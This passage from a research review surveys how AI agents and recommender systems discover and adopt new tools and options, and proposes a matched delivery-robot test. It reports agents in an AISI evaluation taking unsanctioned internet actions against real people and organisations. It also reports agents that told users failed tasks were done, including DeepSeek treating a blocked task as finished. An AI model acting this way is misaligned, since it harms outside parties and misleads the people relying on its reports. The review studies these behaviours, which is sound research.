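The researchers also compared copies of Command A Reasoning trained on narrow and broad sets of tasks. On AppWorld, the copy trained only on AppWorld tasks used the solution in 3.7% of attempts, against 6.3% for the copy trained on varied command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 41% and 50%. Nearly all of this difference arose because the narrowly trained copy found the file less often. Both copies used the file about 63% of the time once they had found it.

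Both copies learned from the shortest successful run on each training task. This choice may discourage looking around, because a run with a detour is less likely to be the shortest. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training agents to use what they find, including removing files during a run and putting them back, but none made the agents use their finds more often.

### Better tools that appear between tasks

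Testing agents with a better tool avoids the problem of cheating that a planted answer raises. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates services in 42 domains and changes their tools over six versions. It renames some tools, splits others into several, or merges a sequence of steps into one call. The old tools sometimes remain beside the new ones and sometimes disappear, so the benchmark includes both improvable and blocked tasks. For each task and version, a program found the shortest of the call sequences the researchers had built.

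To measure whether agents benefit from improvements, Qiao and colleagues take the tasks whose shortest path has just become shorter. A failed task scores 0, and a completed one scores

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{calls on the shortest path}}{\text{calls the agent made}},\,1\right).$$

The average is called the *improvement discovery rate*. If a merged tool cuts a job from five calls to three, an agent that always completes the job the old way scores 0.6, and so does one that always takes the new route but completes only 60% of its tasks. Interpreting the rate therefore also requires the success rate and the calls the agent made.

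GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold did best over all tasks, completing 42% of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash also completed 42%, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 30%. On the tasks they completed, these three scored between 61% and 68% on the ratio above, so they usually made more calls than necessary. The extra calls could come from keeping to longer routes or from searching for the right tool. Each version stayed fixed during a task, so no tool appeared while an agent was working.

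Qiao and colleagues also tested methods that let agents save successful procedures and reuse them in later versions. The saved procedures helped at first, but the benefit didn't reliably last as the tools changed. Their own system, STEWARD, records which procedures depend on which tools and revises only the ones a change affects. They report that it helped agents recover from broken procedures and adopt more efficient tools.

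Training can also make an agent favor particular tools. *ToolAnchor* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers gave three new image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained to do research mainly with text. Across 100 tasks, it called the new tools 3.0 times per task, compared with 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.1 for a general-purpose Qwen model. The new tools made up 8% of its calls, compared with 26% for Gemini and 38% for Qwen.

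Tongyi made far more calls overall than Gemini, so comparing the new tools' share of calls exaggerates the difference in how often the two models used them. Tongyi used the simplest new tool, which describes an image, about as often as Gemini did, but it used the tools for locating objects and searching by image less. Tongyi therefore discovered and tried the new tools, and any shortfall was in adoption. The call counts alone don't show whether using the new tools more would have been better, or whether the old tools could have completed the tasks.

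### When experience stops an agent from checking

Agents that start with an empty record lack the routine of a delivery robot that has used the ramp for months. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents this kind of experience with a tool and then changed the tool. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting through a calendar service that expected participants under the label "attendees". The service then changed the label to "guests". It still accepted calls with the old label but stored the meeting without participants.

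Xu and colleagues compared three groups on the same final task. One had no experience, one had completed a similar task on the current version, and one had completed the similar task on the other version. They used six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Documentation | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what a value means | 63% | 100% | 23% |
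| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

The 49% figure comes from cases in which the agent's tool definition already listed the new label or value. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the job was done. The task was blocked, but the agent received no sign of this.

The agents with current experience are closer to a robot whose ramp still works. Agents with either kind of experience searched the documentation before their first attempt to change anything in at most 6% of runs. Agents without experience searched it first in every run where only the documentation gave the labels, and in 70% of runs where a number's meaning had changed. If the service had added a faster way to schedule meetings, most experienced agents would have had no chance to read about it in the documentation.

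Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the stored result after each change did help, but it more than doubled the agent's model calls. As recently as July 2026, *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) had described the adaptation of agents with outdated memories to a changed tool as untested.

Memory can also help agents. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests agents on tools whose names change during a task, and counts how often they call a name that no longer works. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 2.3 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.9 times. Adding a persistent memory cut Gemini's figure to 0.4. This result may differ from Xu and colleagues' because a call to a missing tool can fail visibly, which gives the agent something useful to remember.

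### Tools that start working during a session

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) changed which tools worked partway through a session. The agent handled a meeting request on each turn and had three groups of tools for finding a free time. The groups did the same job, but only one worked at a time, and their descriptions didn't indicate which. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then continued copies of each session in three ways, with A working again, B still working, or C working for the first time.

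Group C had been on the tool list from the start, but its tools had always failed. As with the robot's "forward" command at the lift doors, the agent had to try them again to find out that they now worked. This was a blocked task because B stopped working when C started.

The table shows the share of calls that went to the working group over the next 25 turns, followed by the share of turns on which the agent completed its work.

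| Model | A works again | B keeps working | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52%, 100% | 52%, 98% | 25%, 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53%, 75% | 86%, 94% | 40%, 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 82%, 99% | 40%, 100% | 17%, 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74%, 74% | 70%, 80% | 23%, 39% |

All four models used group C less than they used group A after A returned, and they completed less of their work. In one session, DeepSeek kept calling group A after A had stopped working. It wrote "All failed", then took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the message. With this partial workaround, it treated the blocked task as finished.

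GPT-5.5 often called several groups on the same turn, which lowered its share of calls to the working group but usually let it complete the job. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller test with six sessions, sending 34% of its calls to group C and completing 99% of its turns.

Ye also prompted agents to keep using whatever had just succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The main score multiplies the share of calls sent to the working group in each successive period, so an agent that sends half its calls there in each of two periods scores 0.25. The prompt raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but hardly helped the other two models.

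The same prompt would probably discourage agents from looking for better tools while their current ones still work. If group B kept working and a faster group C became available, an agent that followed the prompt would stay with B indefinitely. GPT-5.5 tends to call several groups, which scores poorly here but could lead it to a better tool even when nothing has failed. A version of the test in which the old group stays usable would show whether this happens.

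Most tests of changing tools measure how much success declines, and *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) describes benchmarks that add, rename and retire tools in the same way. One example, *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), tested 12 models on 123 real tool servers. Models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did markedly worse after the changes. In one case, an agent had been finding train tickets between two cities with a single direct call. The tool's revised description included an instruction to look up station codes first, and the agent then searched only two stations and missed other tickets. Following new documentation can therefore produce worse results than an agent's old routine.

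### Exploring before there is a task

When an agent has no task to complete, a test needs another way to measure success. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists checkpoints for each of its simulated worlds, such as places to reach, important objects, and things the agent can do with those objects. *Exploration checkpoint coverage* is the share of these checkpoints that the agent finds.

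The agents had up to 100 steps in each of three kinds of text-based world: a household, a science simulation and a crafting game. Each agent then passed its findings to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which attempted tasks in the same worlds. The last column shows how much the findings changed that model's success rate, in percentage points.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in later success |
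|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

The second model did worse with notes from poor exploration than with no notes, because incomplete or repetitive notes gave it more to read without the information it needed. Even a model trained to explore produced harmful notes when it had only ten steps. The small models found few of the checkpoints, but Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, found almost nine in ten.

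Training on tasks reduced coverage in both models that Ye and colleagues tested. This supports the earlier argument that rewarding only task completion can leave an agent with little reason to explore. But the prompt told agents to gather as much useful information as they could, so the test measured how well they explore on request. An agent that explores well when asked might still do nothing if left idle. The worlds also stayed the same throughout, so although every action was unfamiliar to the agents, none became available partway through.

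Ye and colleagues then trained models with coverage as a reward, using one exploration run for every five task runs. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 73.9% with task training alone, 77.2% with exploration training added, and 79.5% when the model with exploration training could also explore before each task. Most of the gain came without exploration before the task. The model with exploration training also lost less performance than the one with task training alone when household tasks had moved objects and changed rules. The success rates don't account for the extra exploration steps, which would matter if each step took time or money.

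Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, found a similar cost when agents explored indiscriminately during set tasks on simulated phones. They compared four training methods at three model sizes, and adding exploration lowered the score in eight of the twelve combinations. Their alternative trains the agent to explore only when it needs information. It rewards a step by

$$\max\{\,q(m),\ \gamma^2 q(m')\,\},$$

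where $q$ estimates how useful the agent's current exploration plan and notes are for completing the task, $m$ is its present notes, and $m'$ is those notes with the newly observed state added. The factor $\gamma^2$ reflects the delay, since the agent needs one step to observe something and another to use it. With $\gamma=0.95$, looking pays only if it makes the notes at least 11% more useful. The formula resembles the robot's break-even calculation, but it counts only benefits within the current task. A lift that would save time on the next hundred deliveries could fail this test on the first.

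Agents may find it easier to choose what to look at than to improve with repeated trials. *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* found that recent models were close to optimal at picking single informative actions in simple tasks, but many failed to improve over a series of connected trials. Regular written summaries let them improve, and helped some of them learn again after the rules changed.

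### Agents that build their own tools

An agent can also gain an action by making it. *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) tested five models on a puzzle with eight locked doors and a limit of 36 actions. Examining a door produced parts and a random key, often one the agent already had. One of the three possible pairs of parts combined into a machine that made the right key for any door. Opening the doors with random keys takes about 30 actions on average, while the ideal route with the machine takes about 17. This was mostly an improvable task, because an agent using random keys can usually finish within the limit.

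| Model | Built the machine | Opened all doors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The agents used the machine in all 28 episodes in which they built it. An agent that has just built a machine already knows about it and presumably meant to use it, and this machine was a legitimate part of the puzzle. These differences may explain the seemingly opposite result with planted solutions. The finding is preliminary because the study used a single puzzle and a single limit, and 28 successes out of 28 are still compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

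Building the machine often wasn't worth the actions it took. An agent that ignored the parts, collected random keys and opened each door once would finish within 36 actions about 82% of the time. The five models together finished in 21 of 40 episodes, or 53%. Between 22% and 43% of their actions made no progress, such as trying combinations that did nothing or making keys they already had. The models tried to create a better action and often succeeded, but used up the actions it could have saved.

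A tool that an agent builds may also work less well than the agent's own checks indicate. *Accepted but Wrong* cites Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, who found a gap between how such tools performed in those checks and on tests the agent hadn't seen.

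## Observations of systems in use

Companies test their systems on real customers, and researchers can study the choices people make outside the laboratory. These data can cover millions of decisions with real consequences, but companies choose which results to publish, and the data often lack a comparison group. Recommender systems offer some of the best field evidence because platforms routinely compare randomly chosen groups of users. Chandak and colleagues' recommendation experiments, though, used simulated users.

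### Why recommenders neglect new items

Every video or product that a recommender could show is an action, so each upload makes a new action available. YouTube alone receives more than 500 hours of video a minute (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*). Recommending is usually an improvable task, because users will still watch older videos if the system ignores a new one.

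*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a recommendation system trained on past clicks can get stuck with wrong predictions. The system shows the items it predicts users will like, users can respond only to what they see, and those responses become its next training data. Suppose it predicts that 5% of users will click on an old video and 3% on a new one, but the new video's true rate is 8%. If it always shows the video with the higher prediction, it never collects the clicks that would correct the 3% estimate.

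Gudmundsson, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, found several reasons besides a lack of clicks for low predictions for new items at Pinterest, where users save images and products to themed boards. The ranking models relied heavily on users' past responses to an item. One search method followed links between items and boards, which favored older items because users had saved them to more boards. Some of the data describing an item took time to compute, and treating that data as missing lowered a new item's score.

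Large recommenders choose items in stages. A retrieval stage selects candidates from the full collection, a ranking stage scores them, and a final stage arranges the page. Gudmundsson and colleagues measured how many new items entered and survived each stage. In Pinterest's related-item recommendations, retrieval returned new items about as often as old ones, but ranking placed most of the new ones too low to appear. This resembles an agent failing to try actions it has already discovered. In search, new items dropped out at retrieval, although a check on a sample of searches found relevant ones in the collection. This is more like an agent failing to discover the actions available to it.

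### Why experiments split both users and items

An ordinary A/B test randomly assigns each user of a live system to one of two versions. It can measure whether exploration annoys users, but not how much it helps new items. Suppose a new video gets its first hundred clicks from users of the exploring version. The other version can then use those clicks to recommend the video too. The video succeeds in both groups, so the test shows no benefit from exploring.

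Su and colleagues prevent this by splitting the items as well as the users. Users in each group see only that group's items, and the researchers often keep all of a creator's items together. The share of items must match the share of users. Suppose a platform could show 100,000 new videos 10 million times in total, or 100 times each. A test on 5% of users has only 500,000 of these showings, which allows five per video if the test includes every video. If it includes only 5% of the videos, it allows 100 per video, the same as in a full launch.

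The groups can also affect each other if both versions learn from the same records, because the version that doesn't explore then benefits from the other's exploration. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias". To avoid it, Su and colleagues trained one model on records from an exploring group and another on records from a non-exploring group, then ran both without exploration. The model trained on the exploring group's records satisfied users more, and its advantage grew over three months. Exploration therefore improved the system's later predictions as well as helping the items it tried.

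### Effects on new items and users

Su and colleagues ran their main experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users. The exploring version reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video received enough positive responses, it left those slots and competed through the ordinary system. The researchers counted only responses after that point, so they measured something close to adoption.

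| Positive responses after leaving the reserved slots | Change in the number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|
| 100 within 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 within 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 within 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million within 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million within 3 months | +53.8% |

The increase at the highest levels suggests that the ordinary system had been missing some videos with very wide appeal. But part of the increase came from changes in the set of available videos. The gap between the groups widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that went on to succeed. Exploration thus changed which new actions arrived, an effect that the bandit results of Whittle and of Zheng and colleagues do not allow for.

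Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos by hiding a random share of them from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when they hid more videos. They infer that discovering more videos would raise it. This is plausible, but they hid a random sample of the whole collection rather than newly discovered videos, and they acknowledge that the benefit may level off as the collection grows.

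A second algorithm, which gave more direct evidence, ranked videos by Thompson sampling. The scores of new and unpopular videos tended to vary more because its estimates for them were less certain. In a six-week test, positive responses to new videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on how the researchers defined "new", and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. In a separate test that divided both users and videos into groups, 5.3% more videos reached 100 later responses within a week.

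Exploration can reduce the time people spend on a platform in the short term. Wang, Lu and colleagues reserved one slot for new and little-watched items in a month-long experiment that also split users and items. Positive responses to new items rose by 2.52%, while the total time users spent on the platform fell by 0.12%. Time spent on small creators' items rose by 5.5%, and creators uploaded more. A company that looked only at total time would have concluded that exploration was slightly harmful.

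### Choosing better trials

More recent work has tried to get more from each trial. A new video may do badly because the system showed it to the wrong people. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter that withholds new video $i$ from user $u$ when

$$p(\text{satisfied}\mid u,i)<\mu_i-2\sigma_i.$$

The left side is the predicted chance that the video will satisfy this user. On the right, $\mu_i$ is the estimated share of all viewers it satisfies, and $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty (standard deviation) of that estimate. With a uniform prior, the cut-off is about 22% for a video that has satisfied 3 of 5 viewers and 50% for one that has satisfied 60 of 100. The system therefore tries a video on a broad audience at first and becomes more selective as evidence accumulates.

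In a live experiment, the filter reduced exploratory showings by 20%, yet the pool of videos the system could recommend grew by 10%. Users were also more satisfied with the new videos they saw. Fewer trials led to more adoption here, so the number of trials can be a poor measure of exploration.

A podcast recommender in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses early signs of listeners' interest to estimate a show's long-term value. In an A/B test, it recommended recent shows as often as before but chose much better ones. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead starts from each new item and looks for suitable users. Only about 30% of users visit its platform, Kwai, on a given day, so the system looks for users who are likely to visit and limits how many items it assigns to each.

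Explicit exploration may matter less than correcting biased predictions. Gudmundsson and colleagues added up the gains from successive changes to Pinterest's related-item recommendations. Better information for the ranking model raised engagement with little-explored items by 18.5%. A bonus for rarely shown items raised it by 3.1%, and a more sophisticated bonus added 5.3%. These totals include only changes that Pinterest launched, not failed attempts, and launch order may have affected the size of each gain.

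### The cost of splitting items

Splitting the items between groups of users makes the comparison cleaner but leaves each user with less choice. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Snap that measured this effect. Two groups, each containing 10% of viewers, used the same recommender, but one could see new content from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time viewing new content and finished 19.0% fewer new stories.

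They model the loss as

$$L=1-p^{1/\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the share of items left. A smaller $\alpha$ means that exceptionally good matches between a user and an item are more common, so losing items costs more. The second group had one seventh as many creators as the first, and the 12.3% loss gives $\alpha\approx14.9$. To keep the loss in viewing time below 5%, each group would need 47% of the users and creators, which leaves room for only one such experiment at a time.

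This formula assumes that match quality has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very good matches don't become rare too quickly. The loss then stays the same however large the platform is, whereas with other distributions it shrinks as the platform grows. The formula underestimated the loss when Shen and colleagues gave a group only 2% of creators, and their data can't be used to determine which distribution is right.

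In a normal experiment, both groups lose a similar amount of choice, so most of the loss cancels out of the comparison. The loss can still matter if exploration works differently when users have less to choose from. Shen and colleagues also hid 10% of all items from individual viewers without splitting creators, and total viewing time fell by 1.18% (±0.71 percentage points). This suggests that most items have close substitutes, so a recommender can miss many new actions with little harm to any one user.

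In the experiment Gudmundsson and colleagues designed at Pinterest, one group of users sees only items that existed when the experiment began. The other group also sees new items but loses an equal number of randomly chosen items, so both groups have the same number to choose from. The researchers decided against splitting items because they considered it too expensive across several products and collections, and too limiting for users and for the number of experiments they could run.

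In 2025, access to new items increased shopping sessions on Pinterest by 18.5%. Gudmundsson and colleagues describe this as 5.3 times the gain for sessions overall in North America, which implies an overall gain of about 3.5%. They also report that the overall gain has risen 24% since 2024, which would mean it grew from about 2.8% to 3.5%. The experiment measures the benefit of all new items, including those Pinterest would have recommended without any special effort to explore, so it can't isolate the benefit of exploration.

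### Restaurants and commuting routes

Customers of a food-delivery service decide for themselves when to explore, whereas engineers made that decision for the systems in the recommender experiments. *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice* (Schulz, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers, about eight each. Customers can generally still order from their usual restaurant, so when they choose an unfamiliar one, they are exploring voluntarily.

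When the customers tried new restaurants, they were drawn to ones whose quality was uncertain, used a restaurant's features to predict whether they would like it, and adjusted how much they explored according to the average restaurant quality in their city. Stojić and colleagues had similar findings about features in the laboratory, as did Gershman and Niv about average success, but here the customers were spending their own money.

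The data support the view that people explore even when no failure prompts them, but they don't establish why. Someone may order from a new restaurant to learn whether it is good, or because they are tired of their usual meal. Schulz and colleagues also didn't randomly assign uncertainty to restaurants, so the restaurants customers were uncertain about may have differed from familiar ones in other ways that attracted them.

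Commuters seem to explore less readily. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) studied a two-day strike on the London Underground in February 2014. The strike closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time, so many commuters had to find another route. If their old routes had been the best available, they should have returned to them once the stations reopened.

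The researchers used electronic travel card records to follow people who travelled during the morning rush on all 18 working days without a strike between 19 January and 15 February. Some kept their new routes after the strike, which suggests that they had been missing a better option while their old route worked. The strike temporarily turned an improvable task into a blocked one. This forced people to search for other routes, and some continued to benefit from what they found after the strike ended.

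Poor information probably contributed. The Underground map shows how lines connect but distorts distances, and the effect was stronger for commuters from areas where the map was more distorted. Larcom and colleagues argue in the published version that the time and effort of searching are unlikely on their own to explain why people had stayed on worse routes. Suppose a commuter thinks an unfamiliar route has a 10% chance of saving 2 minutes a trip, and otherwise adds 10 minutes to a single trip. By the earlier break-even calculation, trying it saves time on average if more than 45 trips remain, or about nine weeks of morning commutes.

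The records in the 2015 version cover only six working days after the strike, so they provide limited evidence of how long the changes lasted. They also exclude anyone who stopped using the network altogether, such as a commuter who discovered that cycling was faster. Keeping a new route doesn't prove that it was quicker, since a commuter might prefer it because it was less crowded or passed a good place for breakfast.

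Both studies mainly show how people respond to options they haven't tried, which may not be newly available. The alternative commuting routes existed before the strike, and many of the unfamiliar restaurants had probably been available for some time. The results differ, perhaps because a delivery service lists unfamiliar restaurants whenever someone orders, while a commuter has little reason to look at the map again. An unfamiliar meal can also be enjoyable in itself, whereas a bad route may make someone late for work.

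### Agents that use unintended access

Software agents sometimes use access that nobody meant them to have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in August that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security evaluation. The actions targeted real people and organisations. According to the technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The agents were trying to solve a challenge they had been set, so these actions were new means to an existing goal. In most such incidents the agents are likewise pursuing an assigned goal, so the incidents can't show whether agents would explore without a task.

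AISI's count includes the uneventful runs that a report of a single incident omits, so it gives a rate, which is about 8%. But that rate may not apply to ordinary use. Out-Law News reports that AISI deliberately provided internet access, disabled some safeguards, and didn't explicitly tell the agents what they were prohibited from doing. The rate also combines agents that were stuck with agents that could have solved the challenge by permitted means, and only the second group could provide evidence of opportunity-seeking. A planted-solution test can avoid this problem by including tasks that researchers already know an agent can complete.

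## How opportunity-seeking could be measured

A planted-solution test on tasks that an agent can already complete would still measure only part of opportunity-seeking, because the agent has no long-standing routine to interrupt and the solution is there from the start. No accepted measure of the whole process appears to exist. The test proposed below combines parts of published tests, and nobody seems to have run it in this form.

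The closest existing measure is Qiao and colleagues' improvement discovery rate. They also report a degradation adaptation rate, which applies the same formula to tasks whose best path has become longer or costlier. Comparing the two rates is similar to comparing improvable tasks with blocked ones, but the rates cover different tasks, and one set may be harder. With STEWARD's method of updating saved procedures, GPT-5.5 scored 29.1% on improvements and 31.2% on degradations when the researchers counted calls. When they weighted calls by estimated cost, it scored higher on improvements (31.3%) than on degradations (29.6%).

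Neither rate shows whether an agent failed to find the better path, found it without trying it, or tried it and went back to the old one. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) also tests agents on changing tools, but it doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it measures only success, transfer between tasks and the amount of text processed.

### Finding wasted moves in a log

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score an agent from its actions alone. The agent walks around a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold subtasks, some of which count only after the agent has completed others. A subtask is *pending* if the agent knows where it is and has completed any subtasks it depends on. What the agent knows at each step determines which moves could be useful.

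| What the agent knows | Useful moves |
|---|---|
| No subtask is pending | Towards cells it hasn't entered |
| The final goal is pending | Towards the goal |
| Other subtasks are pending, and it has entered every cell | Towards a pending subtask |
| Other subtasks are pending, and some cells remain | Towards either |

A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful cell is an error, unless it enters a new cell. This rule would miss an agent that paces between two targets, because every step brings it closer to one of them. When there are several targets, Park and colleagues therefore also use a "stale score",

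$$S=c+e+n,$$

which covers the moves since the agent last completed a subtask or entered a new cell. Here $c$ is the number of separate loops the agent has closed. It adds one to $e$ each time it crosses the same link between cells beyond the second time, and one to $n$ each time it visits the same cell beyond the second time. Any move that raises $S$ is an error.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor it already knows, through cells A, B, C, B, A, B and C. Going to C and back to A leaves $S$ at 0. The next step, from A to B, is the third crossing of that link and the third visit to B, so $S$ rises to 2. The last step raises it to 3. These two steps count as errors, even if both led towards some target.

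Across 13 models, those with fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often ($R^2=0.947$, using the logarithm of the error rate). Exploitation errors had almost no relationship with success ($R^2=0.006$). The log also showed differences between models with the same success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every map, but Gemini explored more in the second half of its runs. Park and colleagues advise against using the error rates alone to rank agents, because each rate depends on how many steps called for exploration or exploitation, and that number depends on the path the agent took.

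This score is unsuitable for improvable tasks because of its rule for pending goals. Once the delivery robot knows that the ramp leads upstairs, its goal is pending, and every step back along a familiar corridor to look for a lift counts as an exploitation error. A robot that ignored all lifts could get a perfect score. A test of opportunity-seeking can still score each step by what the agent knew at the time.

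### Separating exploration from use

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, divide the reward an agent misses into two parts. Let $R^*$ be the most reward anyone could get in an episode, $R$ the agent's actual reward, and $R^\sigma$ the reward an ideal planner would get if it knew only what the agent has found so far. Then

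$$\underbrace{R^*-R}_{\text{missed reward}}=\underbrace{(R^*-R^\sigma)}_{\text{exploration gap}}+\underbrace{(R^\sigma-R)}_{\text{exploitation gap}}.$$

In their example, the highest reward an agent can get is 15. At first it gets 9, which is the best it could do with what it knows, so the whole shortfall of 6 is an exploration gap. It then explores and gets only 3, but it finds a path that would let an ideal planner get 12. The shortfall doubles to 12, although the exploration gap halves to 3. The agent would seem to have got worse if we looked only at its reward.

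A robot that rides the lift once and returns to the ramp has an exploitation gap of 4 minutes a trip, because an ideal planner with the same records would use the lift. A robot that has never ridden the lift has an exploration gap of the same size. The method therefore distinguishes failing to adopt the lift from earlier failures, but not failing to discover it from failing to try it, since a robot that never saw the lift has the same gap as one that saw it and drove past.

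It also requires a reliable way to compute the best plan from the agent's records. Grams and colleagues used an exact search in small mazes and grids of rooms where actions always had the same result. When they replaced the search with a language model, the estimates became unreliable.

Testing the two abilities separately is worthwhile because a model can be better at one than the other. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that language models were worse than simple linear regression at using existing data to choose actions. The models were more useful for suggesting what to try when there were many possible actions with meaningful descriptions.

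### Building the matched test

A language-model agent could play the delivery robot in a simulated building, issuing commands and reading how long each trip took. The basic test has four steps:

1. The agent delivers parcels by ramp until it has a routine, for example until it has used the ramp on 19 of its last 20 trips. It keeps its record of these trips.
2. The researchers save the session and make three identical copies.
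3. In the first copy, the lift opens and the ramp keeps working. In the second, the lift opens and the ramp closes for 20 trips. In the third, nothing changes.
4. Each copy continues for another 100 trips.

The settling stage matters because experience can stop an agent from checking, as Xu and colleagues found. Some agents may never settle, and excluding them would bias the sample toward agents with strong habits, so researchers should report how many settle.

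The copy with the closed ramp shows whether the robot can find and operate the lift when it has to. The ramp then has to reopen, because adoption can be compared between the copies only when the robot can choose either route. Similarly, the London strike revealed commuters' habits only after the stations reopened. The unchanged copy shows how much the robot earns without the lift and how often it looks for other routes even though the ramp is open.

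Researchers can then vary how the agent could learn of the lift. They can announce it in a message between trips, or list it in the status text that the agent reads before every trip. For a hidden change, they can borrow a set-up from *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), in which an agent has to call a search function to find tools, and any tool it finds stays available for the rest of the session. In the matched test, the lift command would start to appear in search results after the change, while the ramp command stayed loaded, so the agent would have no need to search. The original set-up returns a failure message for any tool outside the reference solution, which would have to change because an improvable task needs the old tool to keep working.

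The lift's value should vary too. A better lift takes 6 minutes, a useless one takes 16, and a harmful one damages parcels. In one version, the three lifts should look the same until the agent tries them, because if the agent always knew which kind it had, the test would measure reading more than exploration. In another, the documentation should describe the lifts accurately, to test whether the agent reads it and avoids the bad ones. In a related variant, Engländer and colleagues hid the correct solution among 50 altered ones and gave a checksum to identify it. The agent interacted with the planted material in 25% of attempts, compared with 37% for a single plain file.

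Permission is the other factor to vary. The instructions can permit any route, not mention routes, or forbid the lift. Suppose the agent tries the lift in 30% of runs when the instructions don't mention routes and in 85% when they permit any route. Doubt about permission then explains much of its reluctance. If the rate is 30% in both cases, inattention or lack of interest is a more likely explanation. When the lift is forbidden, trying it breaks the instructions, so researchers should report these runs separately and treat a low rate as a good result.

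To test the agent with no task, researchers would give it a period without parcels, when it could look around, before deliveries resumed. They would count discoveries and trials during that period and adoption afterwards. Checkpoint coverage could show how widely the agent explored. A rise in empowerment would be a poor substitute, since a lift that only saves time may not increase it. Most language-model agents act only when they receive a message, and the wording of that message could itself prompt exploration. "No parcels are waiting. You may act or wait" is fairly neutral, whereas "Use this time well" is close to an instruction to explore.

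Three kinds of announcement, three values and three levels of permission make 27 combinations, or 54 with both an open and a closed ramp. A smaller first experiment could start from one standard case, such as a visible, better and permitted lift, and change one factor at a time. That leaves seven settings, or 14 with both ramp conditions, but it would miss some combined effects. For example, an agent might obey a ban when someone has announced the lift but forget the ban after finding the lift on its own.

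### Defining the scores

The log of each run supplies the following scores.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Share of runs in which the agent receives information that the lift is available |
| Trial given discovery | Share of those runs in which it then rides the lift at least once |
| Adoption given a successful trial | Share of runs with a successful ride in which it later uses the lift on, say, at least 80% of the trips where the lift is better |
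| Delay | Number of trips between the change and the first ride |
| Wasted trials | Rides that the agent had no good reason to take, given what it already knew |
| Share of the available gain | How much of the possible improvement the agent achieved |

Suppose the robot discovers the lift in 90% of runs with the ramp open, tries it in 30% of those, and adopts it in 80% of the runs with a successful trial. If every trial succeeds, it adopts the lift in

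$$0.9\times0.3\times0.8=21.6\%$$

of all runs. Suppose each rate is 90% when the ramp has closed for a while. Overall adoption is then $0.9\times0.9\times0.9=72.9\%$, or 3.4 times as high. Trial accounts for a factor of 3, later adoption for only about 1.1, and discovery for none of the difference. If some trials fail, the product needs another factor for the share that succeed. For example, if only half of the robots that try the lift have a successful ride, 21.6% falls to 10.8%.

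Overall adoption rates are easier to compare than adoption rates among robots that have successfully tried the lift. When the ramp is open, the robots that try the lift do so by choice and may be more likely to change routes in general, whereas nearly all robots try it when the ramp is closed, including those that would otherwise avoid it. A difference in adoption after a successful trial could therefore reflect which robots completed one in each condition.

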